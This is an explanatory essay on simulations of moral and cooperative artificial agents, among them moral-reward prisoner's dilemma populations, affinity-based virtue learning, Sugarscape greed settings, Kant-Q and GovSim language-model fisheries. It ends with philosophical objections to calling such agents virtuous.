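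Each of the nine populations contained eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In every episode, each agent looked at every other agent's last move, picked a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with it. This made 16 games per episode, and agents that were picked more often played more of them. The payoffs were harsher than before, with 4 for the exploiter, 0 for its victim and 1 each for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation still gave 3 each.

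Each agent had two small neural networks, one for choosing partners and one for playing. Throughout, it chose a partner at random 10 per cent of the time and a move at random 5 per cent of the time. The researchers ran each population for 30,000 episodes and averaged over 20 runs.

| Majority type | Cooperation in the whole population |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | About 70% by the end |
| Kindness | About 70%, after a dip to about 60% |
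| Deontological | About 60% |
| Equality | Lower than in the three populations above |
| Anti-utilitarian | Lowest of all nine |

Most of this pattern follows from the make-up of the populations. When the majority is utilitarian, deontological or kind, ten of the 16 agents (62.5 per cent) belong to a type whose reward favours cooperation over defection. A population-wide cooperation rate of 60 or 70 per cent therefore doesn't show that the moral majority made the other agents more cooperative.

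In most populations, the selfish agent learned mostly to defect. With a utilitarian majority, it cooperated more for a while, but its cooperation fell to 10 per cent in the second half of the runs. Among equality agents, it cooperated nearly 40 per cent of the time.

So the least dependable of the pro-social agents had the best influence on the selfish one. This is more likely to be because equality agents respond to their partners than because they cooperated about 40 per cent of the time in that population, which is the explanation Tennant and colleagues give. A partner's average rate of cooperation gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate, since defecting brings one more point whatever the partner does. But an agent that is rewarded for matching its partner, and can see the partner's last move, does well to copy that move. A selfish agent surrounded by copiers gets 3 points a round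 if it keeps cooperating and 1 if it keeps defecting. Kind agents offer it no such incentive, because they cooperate with everyone. Danielson's conditional cooperators had the same advantage over his unconditional ones, though he had to build the condition in by hand.

Partner choice may also account for some of the selfish agent's cooperation. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that, under two partner-selection rules, learning agents are driven towards cooperation as long as the population varies enough. Tennant and colleagues let agents choose partners in all nine populations, so their figures don't separate the effect of moral neighbours from that of partner choice.

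### The agents that chose to be cheated

The strangest result came from the population with eight deontological agents. These agents almost always cooperated, and they tended to pick as partners the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which repeatedly defected against them.

This is good for their reward. A deontological agent loses 5 whenever it defects against a partner that has just cooperated. It never does so on purpose, but 5 per cent of its moves are random and half of those are defections. With a cooperative partner, it therefore loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game. With a partner that nearly always defects, a random defection almost never incurs the penalty, so the expected loss is close to zero. But the agent also gives up about 3 game points per game, because the partner exploits it.

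Tennant and colleagues call the behaviour self-sabotaging and warn that a narrowly defined norm can reward the worst members of a population. Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned especially high game payoffs there. Deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, and pro-social agents in general earned less than selfish and anti-social ones.

BridgeWorld never put helpers and free riders with different rewards in the same population. This study does, and it finds that the pro-social agents get exploited. It does not show whether a population would keep producing such agents, because an agent that scores badly does not die or get replaced, and its type never becomes rarer.

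The same researchers have since fine-tuned language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the deontological and utilitarian rewards but not the virtue ones. The evidence on virtue rewards still comes from the small learning agents of 2023 and 2024.

### Affinity to a virtuous policy

A kind agent in these experiments has no interest in points, so it never has to resist a temptation. The designer could instead leave the ordinary reward in place and pull the agent towards virtuous conduct at the same time. Affinity-based reinforcement learning does this. The designer writes down a model policy π₀, called a prior, which gives the probability of each action for an agent with the desired virtue. The learning agent then maximises

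J = E[R] − λL

where E[R] is its expected reward, L is the average squared difference between its own action probabilities and those in π₀, and λ sets how much the difference matters. With λ at zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The technique began outside ethics. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* describes how Charl Maree and Christian Omlin used it to train investment agents with different personalities. A highly conscientious agent preferred property and an extraverted one preferred shares. The designers did not have to work out a reward for being conscientious, because they only had to describe how such an investor would spread its money. The paper also proposes treating a prior that favours honest actions as a model of honesty.

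Vishwanath and Omlin (2024) applied the method to virtue in *Exploring Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Designing Artificial Virtuous Agents in Stochastic Environments*. Their agent is again an immigration officer who is tempted by bribes and risks arrest, in a setting inspired by the video game *Papers, Please*. According to Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, the method moved the agent's behaviour towards the prior at every arrest probability tried. The agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased, and for large λ the frequency approached the one in the prior.

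For example, suppose that the officer can only accept or refuse a bribe, that accepting is worth 1 more than refusing after allowing for the risk of arrest, and that, under the prior, the officer refuses 90 per cent of the time. If *p* is the probability of refusing, the objective is (1 − *p*) − λ(*p* − 0.9)². It is highest at *p* = 0.9 − 1/(2λ), or at zero if that number is negative. If arrest is so likely that accepting is worth 1 less than refusing, the objective is highest at *p* = 0.9 + 1/(2λ), or at 1 if that number is greater than 1.

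| λ | Refuses when bribes pay | Refuses when bribes cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 50 | 89% | 91% |

The middle column reproduces the reported pattern, so the pattern nearly follows from the formula. The experiment adds evidence that a learning algorithm can find such a policy in a setting with chance events. The last column shows that when honesty is already in the agent's interest, a strong pull towards an imperfect prior makes it take bribes it would otherwise refuse. A designer who raises λ to protect the agent from temptation therefore also ties it more closely to any mistakes in the prior.

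In this example, honesty is a frequency, as justice was in Lasquety-Reyes's simple model. His justice score drifted to one extreme or the other, whereas the affinity term models a lasting disposition better because it keeps pulling the agent back to the same level. But a frequency doesn't distinguish a random lapse from the one bribe in ten that a decent officer might accept, say, to let a desperate family through. To capture that difference, the designer would have to write a separate prior for each kind of situation, and Ghasemi and Crowley expect priors for complex problems to be hard to build.

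They also point out that the environment held a single agent, with a probability of arrest set from outside. No other agent could respond to the officer's honesty or take advantage of it. They suggest checking whether such a disposition survives a change of partners or incentives, which a single-agent environment allows only in part.

### What two-player games leave out

The standard games make a design easier to judge than BridgeWorld does. Readers can work out what each reward favours from a table of four outcomes, and can compare the results with decades of work on the same games. The selfish agent also provides a clear baseline in every pairing. In BridgeWorld, readers have to guess the hybrid e-type's reward.

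The drawback of these two-player games is that none of the agents shares a resource with a group. Even the population of 16 plays separate games between two agents. A defector takes its gain from one partner. The others can see its last move and choose someone else next time, which Hardin's herdsmen cannot do because they all share one pasture.

Not all of these rewards would work equally well in such a setting. In the ten-user game described earlier, a utilitarian agent would still hold back. An agent rewarded for kindness would too, provided the designer had defined holding back as kind beforehand. An equality reward would help little, because if all ten users take a unit, they end up equally badly off, and an agent rewarded only for equality has no incentive to change.

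## Agents that cooperate without being designed as virtuous

Designers can also get agents to share a resource without naming any part of the agents after a virtue. The results from these agents are a baseline for the virtue simulations, because designing in a virtue adds little if simpler agents do as well.

### Greed as a single number

In Lasquety-Reyes's version of Sugarscape, temperance resulted from four scores that could conflict. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2024), in *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, built their own version and represented an agent's entire ethics with one number, a selfishness factor *s* from 0 to 1. Their agents gather two resources, sugar and spice, and can also trade, lend, reproduce, spread disease, and kill each other for their stores.

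The rule comes from Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness after subtracting the unhappiness, with everyone counting equally. Bentham described how to add this up person by person, a procedure known as the hedonic calculus. Kremer-Herman and Gupta's agents use it to choose where to move:

utility = *s* × (own happiness) + (1 − *s*) × (total happiness of the others affected)

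At *s* = 0.5, the agent gives itself the same weight as anyone else, as Bentham advocated. At *s* = 0, it is a pure altruist that ignores what happens to itself, and at *s* = 1, it is a pure egoist.

Suppose a rich cell would give an agent 6 units of happiness and reduce the happiness of each of three neighbours by 1 unit, while a poor cell would give it 2 units and harm nobody. The rich cell scores 6*s* − 3(1 − *s*) and the poor one 2*s*, so the agent takes the rich cell if *s* is above about 0.43. The utilitarian takes the rich cell because its net gain of 3 units is larger than the poor cell's gain of 2.

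Each run began with 250 agents and lasted 5,000 steps, or at least fifty lifetimes. Kremer-Herman and Gupta tried 101 values of *s* on the same 100 random starting worlds, and all agents in a run had the same *s*.

| Selfishness factor | Societies that died out | Societies that ended larger than they began |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 31% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.06 to 0.80, except 0.50 | 1 to 2% | 98 to 99% |
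| 0.50 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.81 to 0.85 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | 21% | 77% |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 62% | 36% |

Most of the purely selfish societies collapsed early, when strong agents killed weaker ones for their resources. Most of the purely selfless ones collapsed because agents gave up food they needed, which sometimes went unused.

Giving altruists a weight of 0.01 on their own happiness prevented nearly all their collapses. A pure altruist has no reason to prefer eating to starving when the choice does not affect its neighbours, and any weight above zero breaks that tie. So small a weight would rarely have changed the altruists' choices if they had been dying to bring others large benefits. Their collapses may therefore have had more to do with ties in the rule than with the dangers of generosity.

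The scale also makes the surviving societies sound greedier than they were. An agent with *s* = 0.8 gives itself four times as much weight as each neighbour, so four neighbours together weigh as much as it does. At *s* = 0.95, it would take nineteen. Societies began to fail in large numbers at about the point where the greediest agent in an ordinary neighbourhood gave itself more weight than all its neighbours combined.

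Kremer-Herman and Gupta treat the even balance at 0.50 as the best setting. The society survived all 100 runs at that setting, but this is weak evidence that it is the best, because a society with a 1.2 per cent risk of extinction in each run would also survive all 100 about 30 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger that almost any mixture of motives between 0.01 and 0.80 works. BridgeWorld's selfish/selfless agents also did better than its selfish ones.

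Within each of these societies, every agent had the same mix of motives. A society in which every agent is 75 per cent selfish may fare quite differently from one in which three-quarters of the agents are egoists and the rest are altruists. Kremer-Herman and Gupta leave the second kind to future work, so free riders could not exploit more generous neighbours in their simulations.

### Letting greed adapt

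In *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, Kremer-Herman and Jiang (2025) let each agent's selfishness, *s*, change during its life. At the end of every step, the agent calculates how long it could survive on what it has stored. If that time is shorter than it was a step earlier, the agent becomes greedier and *s* rises by 0.01. Otherwise, it becomes more generous and *s* falls by 0.01.

They compared fixed and adaptive agents in 200 starting worlds.

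| Starting selfishness | Died out with fixed greed | Died out with adaptive greed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 83 | 61 |
| 0.5 (utilitarian) | 0 | 13 |
| 1 (egoist) | 89 | 26 |

Adaptation helped the egoists most, raising their survival from 55.5 to 87 per cent. Kremer-Herman and Jiang report this gain of 31.5 percentage points as "up to 31.5% higher societal survival". Adaptation harmed the utilitarians, who went extinct in 13 worlds with it and none without it. Both versions faced the same 200 worlds, so this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

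They explain the utilitarians' losses by a sharp fall in selfishness during the violent early period. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which societies with *s* fixed anywhere between 0.01 and 0.49 hardly ever died out. The losses may have come from some agents reaching exactly zero, the one low value known to be dangerous, or from differences between neighbours, since adaptive agents in the same society no longer share one value of *s*. A run with a fixed mixture of values would help decide between these two explanations.

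The adaptive egoists' average selfishness was about 0.52 across all 200 societies, but this figure counts the 26 extinct societies as zero, so the surviving ones must have averaged about 0.60. The same correction raises the adaptive altruists' average from about 0.25 to 0.36. The two groups started at opposite extremes and both moved well away from them, but they did not converge on the same level of selfishness.

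The fixed altruists and egoists also survived more often in the later study than in the 2024 runs. The share of societies that died out fell from 67 to 41.5 per cent for altruists and from 62 to 44.5 per cent for egoists. Chance is unlikely to explain such large drops, and the two studies used different releases of the software. The fixed utilitarians had no extinctions in either study. The later results did not support the claim that pure altruism and pure egoism usually end in collapse.

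### Choosing for everyone at once

The selfishness factor makes an agent care about others, but an agent that cares only about itself can also learn restraint if it evaluates each action as if all players took it. The economist John Roemer defined a Kantian equilibrium as the action that each player would want all players to take. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual standard in game theory, no player can gain by changing only its own action.

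In the ten-user game described earlier, a user gains 0.8 by taking a unit whatever the others do, so the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to take. A Kantian user compares only two outcomes: everyone takes and ends at −1, or everyone holds back and stays at 0. It ignores the gain of 0.8 because that gain exists only when one user acts differently from the rest.

With a renewable resource, agents must also decide how much to take. Suppose five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If all five always ask for the same catch, a year goes as follows.

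| Monthly catch each asks for | What happens to the lake | Catch per agent in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tons | Stays full | 60 tons |
| 10 tons | Stays full | 120 tons |
| 15 tons | Falls to 50 tons, then is empty | 25 tons |
| 20 tons | Is empty after one month | 20 tons |

The best of these is 10 tons. But if the other four agents catch 10 tons each, an agent that catches 20 gets 10 extra tons immediately, and all five share the loss when the lake has 20 fewer tons the next month.

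The idea borrows Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Each agent picks the action that would be best for itself if everyone took it, so the idea doesn't require Kant's motive of duty.

### How Kant-Q learns restraint

The agents in Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), *Kant-Q*, have to discover the best common action without knowing the rules of the game. An ordinary Q-learner, like those of Tennant and colleagues, keeps a value for each of its own actions. A Kant-Q agent keeps a value for each action on the assumption that everyone takes it. In each round it does three things:

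1. It chooses an action, sometimes at random.
2. It observes its own reward, the new state of the game, and whether all the agents chose the same action.
3. If they all did, it corrects the value of that action with the usual Q-learning formula. If they didn't, it changes nothing.

The best policy for an ordinary Q-learner keeps changing, because the other agents change their behaviour while it learns. Kant-Q removes this problem by ignoring every round in which the agents act differently. In the remaining rounds the group behaves like one decision-maker, so the standard proof that a single Q-learner finds the best policy also applies to the group. Bharadwaj and colleagues show that all the agents' values converge to the same numbers and that acting on them gives a Kantian equilibrium. The proof covers symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs.

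Agents that explore independently seldom all make the same move. On the lake, each of the five agents had eight possible catches and chose at random half the time. All five would try a particular catch that none of them currently favoured about once in a million visits, since (0.5/8)⁵ is roughly 0.000001, and training lasted a million steps. Bharadwaj and colleagues solved this by giving all the agents the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The agents then made identical moves throughout training, although each still learned only from its own catch.

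After training, the agents fished for a year.

| How the agents learned | Months the lake lasted, 5 agents | Tons per agent, 5 agents | Months the lake lasted, 200 agents | Tons per agent, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q with a shared seed | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q without a shared seed | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Group's average catch as reward, half of training moves random | 12 | 2 | 5.4 | 48 |
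| Group's average catch as reward, a tenth random | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |

(The lake grew with the number of agents, so 10 tons each was sustainable in both cases.)

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate without a shared seed, because two players with two moves make the same move often enough. In the lake game, agents managed the lake perfectly with a shared seed, but it collapsed without one. Much of the cooperation therefore comes from the shared seed, which is set up before play begins. Bharadwaj and colleagues think this arrangement suits copies of one AI system, which face the same choice and reason in the same way.

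Agents rewarded with the group's average catch resemble the utilitarian agents of the previous section. With little random exploration, five of them caught nearly as much as the Kantians but shared it less equally, since their reward depended only on the total. With more exploration, they almost stopped fishing but the fish stock still lasted all twelve months, so the stock's survival alone is a poor test of whether agents manage a resource well.

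### A free rider on the Kantian lake

Kant-Q has no defence against an agent that doesn't follow the rule. If a defector takes part in training, the other agents don't detect or punish it. They also never update the values of actions that the defector never plays, so their choice among those actions depends on the random initial values. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but didn't test it.

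The published settings are enough to work out what happens if a free rider joins after training. With five agents and the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, the best common rule is for each agent to catch 10 tons when the lake holds 90 or 100 tons, 5 tons when it holds 70 or 80, and nothing when it holds 60 or less, so that the stock can recover. Suppose four agents follow this rule and the fifth, the free rider, requests a fixed amount every month.

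| Free rider asks for | Free rider's catch in a year | Catch of each of the others | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 120 tons | 120 tons | Stays at 100 tons |
| 20 tons | 240 tons | 65 tons | Settles at 80 tons |
| 30 tons | 360 tons | 10 tons | Settles at 60 tons |
| 40 tons | 80 tons | 10 tons | Empty in the second month |

The free rider does best by taking 30 tons a month. After the first month, the lake holds 60 tons of fish, and the other four agents stop fishing to let it refill. The free rider then takes 30 tons, the remaining 30 double, and the stock returns to 60. This repeats each month, so the other four keep waiting for the lake to recover. Their restraint prevents the fish from running out, but only the free rider benefits.

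Hardin foresaw this problem for people who restrain themselves out of conscience. Danielson's conditional cooperators avoided it by testing a partner first. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that agents check whether the others are Kantian and switch to self-interest if they aren't. On a shared lake, however, that switch would end an agent's restraint towards everyone, including the agents that had kept to the rule.

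### Language models on the same lake

The lake comes from GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test language models. Nobody trained these agents on the game. Five copies of a model each read a description of the situation, privately choose a catch, learn what the others caught, and then discuss it in ordinary language. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grass for sheep and with clean river water for factories. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units.

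The instructions encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. Of the fifteen models, GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for a year in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Most of the others never succeeded. The small models usually emptied the lake in the first month, as ordinary Q-learners did.

When Piatti and colleagues stopped the better models from talking to each other, overuse rose by 22 per cent. They also tested separately whether each model could work out a sustainable catch, and the models that did well made the resource last longer. More capable models tend to do better on most tests, so this doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that many collapses came from poor foresight rather than greed.

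Piatti and colleagues then tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking "what if everybody does that?" Average survival rose by four months. But the prompt also gave the agents the correct sustainable limit for the month, by telling them that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than that amount. Agents therefore no longer had to calculate the limit themselves. A control prompt that gave the limit without mentioning everyone else would show how much of the improvement came from the moral reasoning.

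Unlike most of the other experiments, GovSim included a free rider. After three months, a fifth agent joined four GPT-4o agents with instructions to maximise its profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource then survived in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, and the average catch fell from 66 units to 35. In one run the newcomer took a lot at first, but the others persuaded it to take less. The drop in survival from 8 runs to 5 could by itself be due to chance, but the agents also shared their catch much less equally.

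Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the work in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and confirmed that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the universalisation prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. They also found that agents running a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, could lead agents running the weaker GPT-4o-mini to fish more sustainably. However, the weak agents were poor managers that had not been instructed to exploit anyone.

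### Do newer models cooperate more?

More capable models have not reliably cooperated. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering became free riders in public goods games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated dilemmas with an explicit moral setting, and they often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents shared an electricity reserve. Each aimed to keep its own supply running, but they failed because they drew too much.

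The reasoning method in *Theory of Scene* (2026) had a better effect. Agents first work out whether their roles overlap and whether they are competing for the same thing. In an example on GovSim's lake, all five agents then asked for 10 tons in the first month, before anyone had proposed that amount. This is the Kantian answer, but they reached it by dividing the sustainable catch by five.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding laws for the lake as short programs and vote on them. The eight models included versions of Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.4. An agent that got less than 7 tons in a month had to make up the difference from savings or leave the game.

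On a lake that could feed everyone, the group lasted the full year with no one starving in 21 of 40 runs without laws and 30 of 40 with them. The improvement is suggestive, but it was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. On a lake that gradually became too small for five agents, the group succeeded in none of the 40 runs without laws and 1 of 40 with them. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member, then voted them down. When the group instead started with a reserve of 100 units that it could share out by law, it succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, ten of them with all five members still present.

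These laws are close to Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon." Unlike Kant-Q or a generous disposition, they can bind a free rider regardless of its character, but only if the group passes them in time.

No commons experiment seems yet to have given language-model agents named virtues such as temperance or generosity. The nearest work varies something less specific:

- *Social Priors* (2026) trains models to be prosocial or antisocial, and seats one of them at GovSim's lake with four ordinary agents.
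- *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives GovSim's agents relationships with one another.
- *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* sets agents with Kantian instructions among payoff maximisers that share limited computing resources. The Kantian instructions worked with several qualifications, and the results depended on their wording.

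Rehm tested a single law, which would remove one agent, and varied only a sentence added to the instructions, for example about a duty to the community or about acting in one's own interest. Depending on the sentence, agents approved their own removal between 2.5 and 91 per cent of the time. A designer could easily write "you are generous" into a prompt and record generous behaviour. To call that behaviour a disposition, the designer would also have to show that it persists when the next sentence encourages the opposite.

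### The cases side by side

| Case | Shared resource | Source of cooperation | Free riders | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeWorld | Food that use doesn't deplete, and help in danger | Trait values shaped by reward, copying and selection | No separate type added | Deaths per day |
| Tennant and colleagues' population of 16 | None, only games between two agents | Rewards named after moral theories | Selfish and hostile agents | Rate of cooperation and points |
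| Sugarscape with variable greed | Sugar and spice that grow back | Weight on others' happiness | No separate type added | Whether the society survives |
| Kant-Q | Lake that regrows from what is left | Learning only from rounds in which all act alike | Discussed but not tested | Months survived, catch and equality |
| GovSim | The same kind of lake, a pasture or a river | Abilities of the language model, and conversation | One greedy newcomer | Months survived, catch and equality |
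| Rehm's lake | The same kind of lake, with a minimum each agent needs | The same abilities, and laws the agents pass | No separate type added | A full year without starvation |

Only the lake, pasture and river behave like Hardin's commons, where taking too much now leaves less to regrow. In Sugarscape, a stripped cell grows back to its original level, so greed destroyed societies mainly through violence and hunger. The range of greed that was safe in Sugarscape may therefore be unsafe on a lake.

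The measures differ too much to rank the designs. BridgeWorld replaces every agent that dies, so its population cannot go extinct however badly the agents behave. A Sugarscape society can survive after most of its first members have died. Average wealth was highest in the most extreme Sugarscape societies because the poorest agents died first. On the lake, a group can score twelve months out of twelve by catching almost no fish.

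A fair test of virtue would put temperate agents on the lake beside the others. The lake suits the idea of virtue as a mean, because a fisher can take too little as well as too much. But five agents following a one-line rule, to catch a tenth of whatever is in the lake, also catch 120 tons each in a year, the same as Kant-Q. Temperate agents could hardly improve on that while everyone follows the same rule. They might do better if one agent started taking 30 tons a month.

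## What these simulations cannot show about moral character

If temperate agents kept the fish from running out in a lake they shared with a free rider, their designer would have a useful result about managing fish. It would still be unclear whether the agents were temperate in Aristotle's sense, because a virtue depends partly on why an agent acts, and a table of catches doesn't record that. The same doubt applies to BridgeWorld and to the learning agents of Tennant and colleagues. It takes six main forms, and defenders of the simulations have a reply to each, though some replies are much better than others.

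### One pattern of behaviour, several causes

Imagine three BridgeWorld agents that hear a call for help. The first has a courage of 0, so it attempts a rescue whenever the stream level is below 0. The second follows a rule its programmer wrote, "attempt a rescue if the stream level is negative". The third calculates the average number of lives a rescue would gain, which is −*s* at stream level *s*, and attempts one if that number is positive. All three attempt a rescue when the level is negative and stay on the bridge otherwise, so no one could tell them apart from a log of their actions, even over a million calls.

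Moral theories overlap in a similar way. In his thesis, Stenseke discusses Derek Parfit's claim that the best versions of Kantian ethics, rule consequentialism and contractualism forbid the same acts, so that their defenders are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Stenseke finds this controversial but plausible, and thinks the theories agree far more often than they disagree. The more they agree, the harder it is to tell from an agent's conduct which one it follows. *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient on virtue ethics and artificial agents, also notes that any policy can be rewritten as maximising some utility function, such as one that puts a high value on having told the truth. Finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour therefore proves nothing about how the agent decides.

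The best reply is that an experimenter can change the simulated world and see which agents adapt. If the water becomes safer and failed rescuers swim ashore half the time, as in the earlier calculation, a rescue at +0.2 gains 0.1 lives on average. The calculating agent starts attempting such rescues at once, but the rule-follower never does. The agent with the courage value becomes bolder only if its reward favours boldness.

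Behaviour can therefore distinguish one mechanism from another if the test includes conditions in which they produce different behaviour, but it can't identify a moral theory. If the programmer had given the rule-follower the rule "attempt a rescue whenever rescues gain lives on average", it would have adapted as quickly as the calculator.

Readers can also inspect a simulation's program, which they can't do with a person. In BridgeWorld, an agent attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the stream level. Stenseke anticipated the objection that this is deontology in disguise. He replies that he wants traits to produce behaviour that suits the context when no conditional rule applies, and that a neural network as a whole doesn't follow rules even if each of its nodes does. This reply works for his general model, in which networks implement the virtues. BridgeWorld's agents use a number and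 a threshold instead, so the conditional instruction is the whole mechanism. It differs from an ordinary rule only in that experience can change the number.

### Whether it is consequentialism after all

BridgeWorld's agents learn from feedback on their actions, and the death rate measures how well each population did. Stenseke raises the objection that the model could therefore be called consequentialism with learning added. He answers that "it is the agent's character that produces actions", even though outcomes guide the learning.

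His answer is correct about how the agents choose. A bystander compares its courage with the stream level without estimating what will happen.

Stenseke may even concede too much about the agents' learning. The selfish and praise/blame types reward agents for the kind of answer they give, and the program doesn't check whether directions led anyone to food or whether a beggar survived the week. Real consequences affect these agents mainly by killing some of them before they can pass on their traits.

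The objection applies more strongly to how Stenseke scores the populations. He admits that the death rate is a crude utilitarian measure that may hide equality, freedom, respect and justice. A population that shares the risk of rescuing evenly would get the same score as one in which a few heroes take all the risk, if both lost the same number of agents. The agents have no access to the death rate, so they could not aim to lower it.

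His answer also doesn't rule out every kind of consequentialism, since consequentialists don't have to calculate before each act. In the thesis, Stenseke gives the example of people who stop at a red light because they believe the traffic rule does good overall, whether or not that particular stop does any. A consequentialist could recommend courage on the same grounds and let the agent act from habit. Most virtue ethicists add that acting courageously is itself part of living well, and BridgeWorld has no measure of this.

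The Gradient's essay describes an agent whose reasoning would differ from a consequentialist's. Flourishing, on its account, is not a state of the world that an agent should maximise by any available means. Its slogan is "promote *x* *x*-ingly": someone who cares about honesty tries to spread honesty, but only by honest means. Likewise, a mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics. The essay turns this into a decision rule that adds two values:

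value of an act = value of its own honesty + value of the honesty it will lead to later

The values placed on honesty now and honesty later both have upper limits, and the limit on later honesty is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3. A plain truthful answer with no later effect scores 10. A lie that would make the agent far more honest in future scores 0 + 3 = 3. A slightly evasive answer with the same good effect scores 8 + 3 = 11. The agent will therefore be slightly evasive if that makes it much more honest later, but it won't lie for the same benefit.

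BridgeWorld's praise-seekers don't reason like this. Their goal is total praise minus blame, so praise for a rescue an agent hadn't made would count as much as praise it had earned. The islands also fail a condition the essay sets for this kind of agency, that acting on a virtue should normally help the virtue spread. In the population without learning, selection favoured the less courageous agents. The essay contains no experiments, so it remains unknown whether training could produce agents that reason this way.

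### Acting for the right reason

Aristotle required a virtuous agent to know what it is doing, to choose the act for its own sake, and to act from a firm character. BridgeWorld's agents do poorly on all three.

The agents know what they are doing only in a very thin sense. A bystander that answers a call for help bases its decision on the stream level, and nothing in it represents drowning or the value of the other agent's life. When an agent gives food away, it doesn't distinguish a starving beggar from a slightly hungry one.

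The second condition is harder to apply. The agent learned through praise, and Aristotle wouldn't count an act done for praise as done for its own sake. But when the agent answers, it only compares two numbers. The program doesn't consult the e-value at that point, and it works out the reward afterwards. So the agent is acting neither for praise nor for its neighbour's sake, because it has no aim and therefore no good or bad motive.

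The agents' characters can change easily, although one would expect a program to do best on firmness of character. An agent with a generosity of +0.05 starts refusing beggars after a single punished gift, and copying an exemplar can replace an agent's whole character overnight.

The agents also get very little practice at honesty. If everyone who doesn't know the way asks, and everyone tells the truth, 100 agents give about 55 truthful directions in the four days between moves of the food, or roughly one per agent per week. Agents in the praise/blame population live about nine days on average, so most of them practise honesty only once or twice in their lives, and any settled honesty comes mainly from their parents. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts many times over, and these agents have too few chances to do that.

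The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that each kind of mental state is defined by its causes and effects. For a functionalist, pain is whatever responds to injury and makes a creature avoid it. A disposition would likewise be whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour, and a number in a program could play that part as well as a pattern of nerve cells could.

In his thesis, Stenseke accepts that readers can reasonably question whether his functional virtues resemble the human qualities that inspired them. He thinks this criticism misses the point, because he offers a blueprint for useful machines rather than artificial humans. This reply protects the engineering project by giving up the claim that the agents are virtuous in the ordinary sense.

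The bold version keeps the claim that if something plays the whole part that courage plays in a person, it is courage. Courage affects what someone notices, how much they fear it, which risks they consider worth taking and how they feel after failing. BridgeWorld's courage value only responds to one kind of event and selects one of two answers. A bold functionalist would accept that artificial virtue is possible in principle, and would not object to the value being a number. They should still deny that it is courage, because it does so little of what courage does.

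Some critics will want more than the right function. In an imagined debate in the thesis, a sceptic says that a machine can't understand why punching someone is bad unless it can feel pain, and a robot-builder replies that damage sensors and a learning rule would be enough. Stenseke doesn't settle the dispute, but he uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents, which have a built-in capacity to act ethically, and full ethical agents, which also have features such as consciousness and free will. He places technical work in machine ethics in the explicit class, so BridgeWorld doesn't depend on how the dispute is resolved.

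The problem becomes more practical with machines that people meet face to face, such as the social robots to which Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) and other philosophers have applied virtue ethics. Stenseke suggests that people should judge whether such a machine communicates sensibly and politely by interacting with it. This would test manners better than counting deaths does, but it would still test conduct, and a polite machine may have no more of a motive than the rescuers in BridgeWorld.

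### Who decides which number is courage

A programmer could rename "generosity" as "wastefulness" and "honesty" as "indiscretion", and BridgeWorld would produce the same deaths. The program contains three numbers and some thresholds, and Stenseke chose what to call them and which ends would count as flourishing.

By the model's definitions, the selfish agents flourish as they learn to refuse to help others. Stenseke says they become virtuous only in the sense that they learn to maximise selfish behaviour. Most readers will agree, but that judgement comes from Stenseke, since nothing in the learning system distinguishes a good end from a bad one.

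Stenseke's framework contains a partial answer. Plato and Aristotle thought of virtues as the qualities that let something perform its function well, so a designer can begin from what a machine is for. A self-driving truck and a companion robot for children need different traits, and the job limits which ends make sense. This approach helps with a truck but not with the islanders, who have no job. Stenseke judges their e-types by the number of deaths, a standard from outside the agents' own idea of flourishing. An appeal to function also can't show that the function is worth performing, since a robot built for burglary would need patience and a steady hand too.

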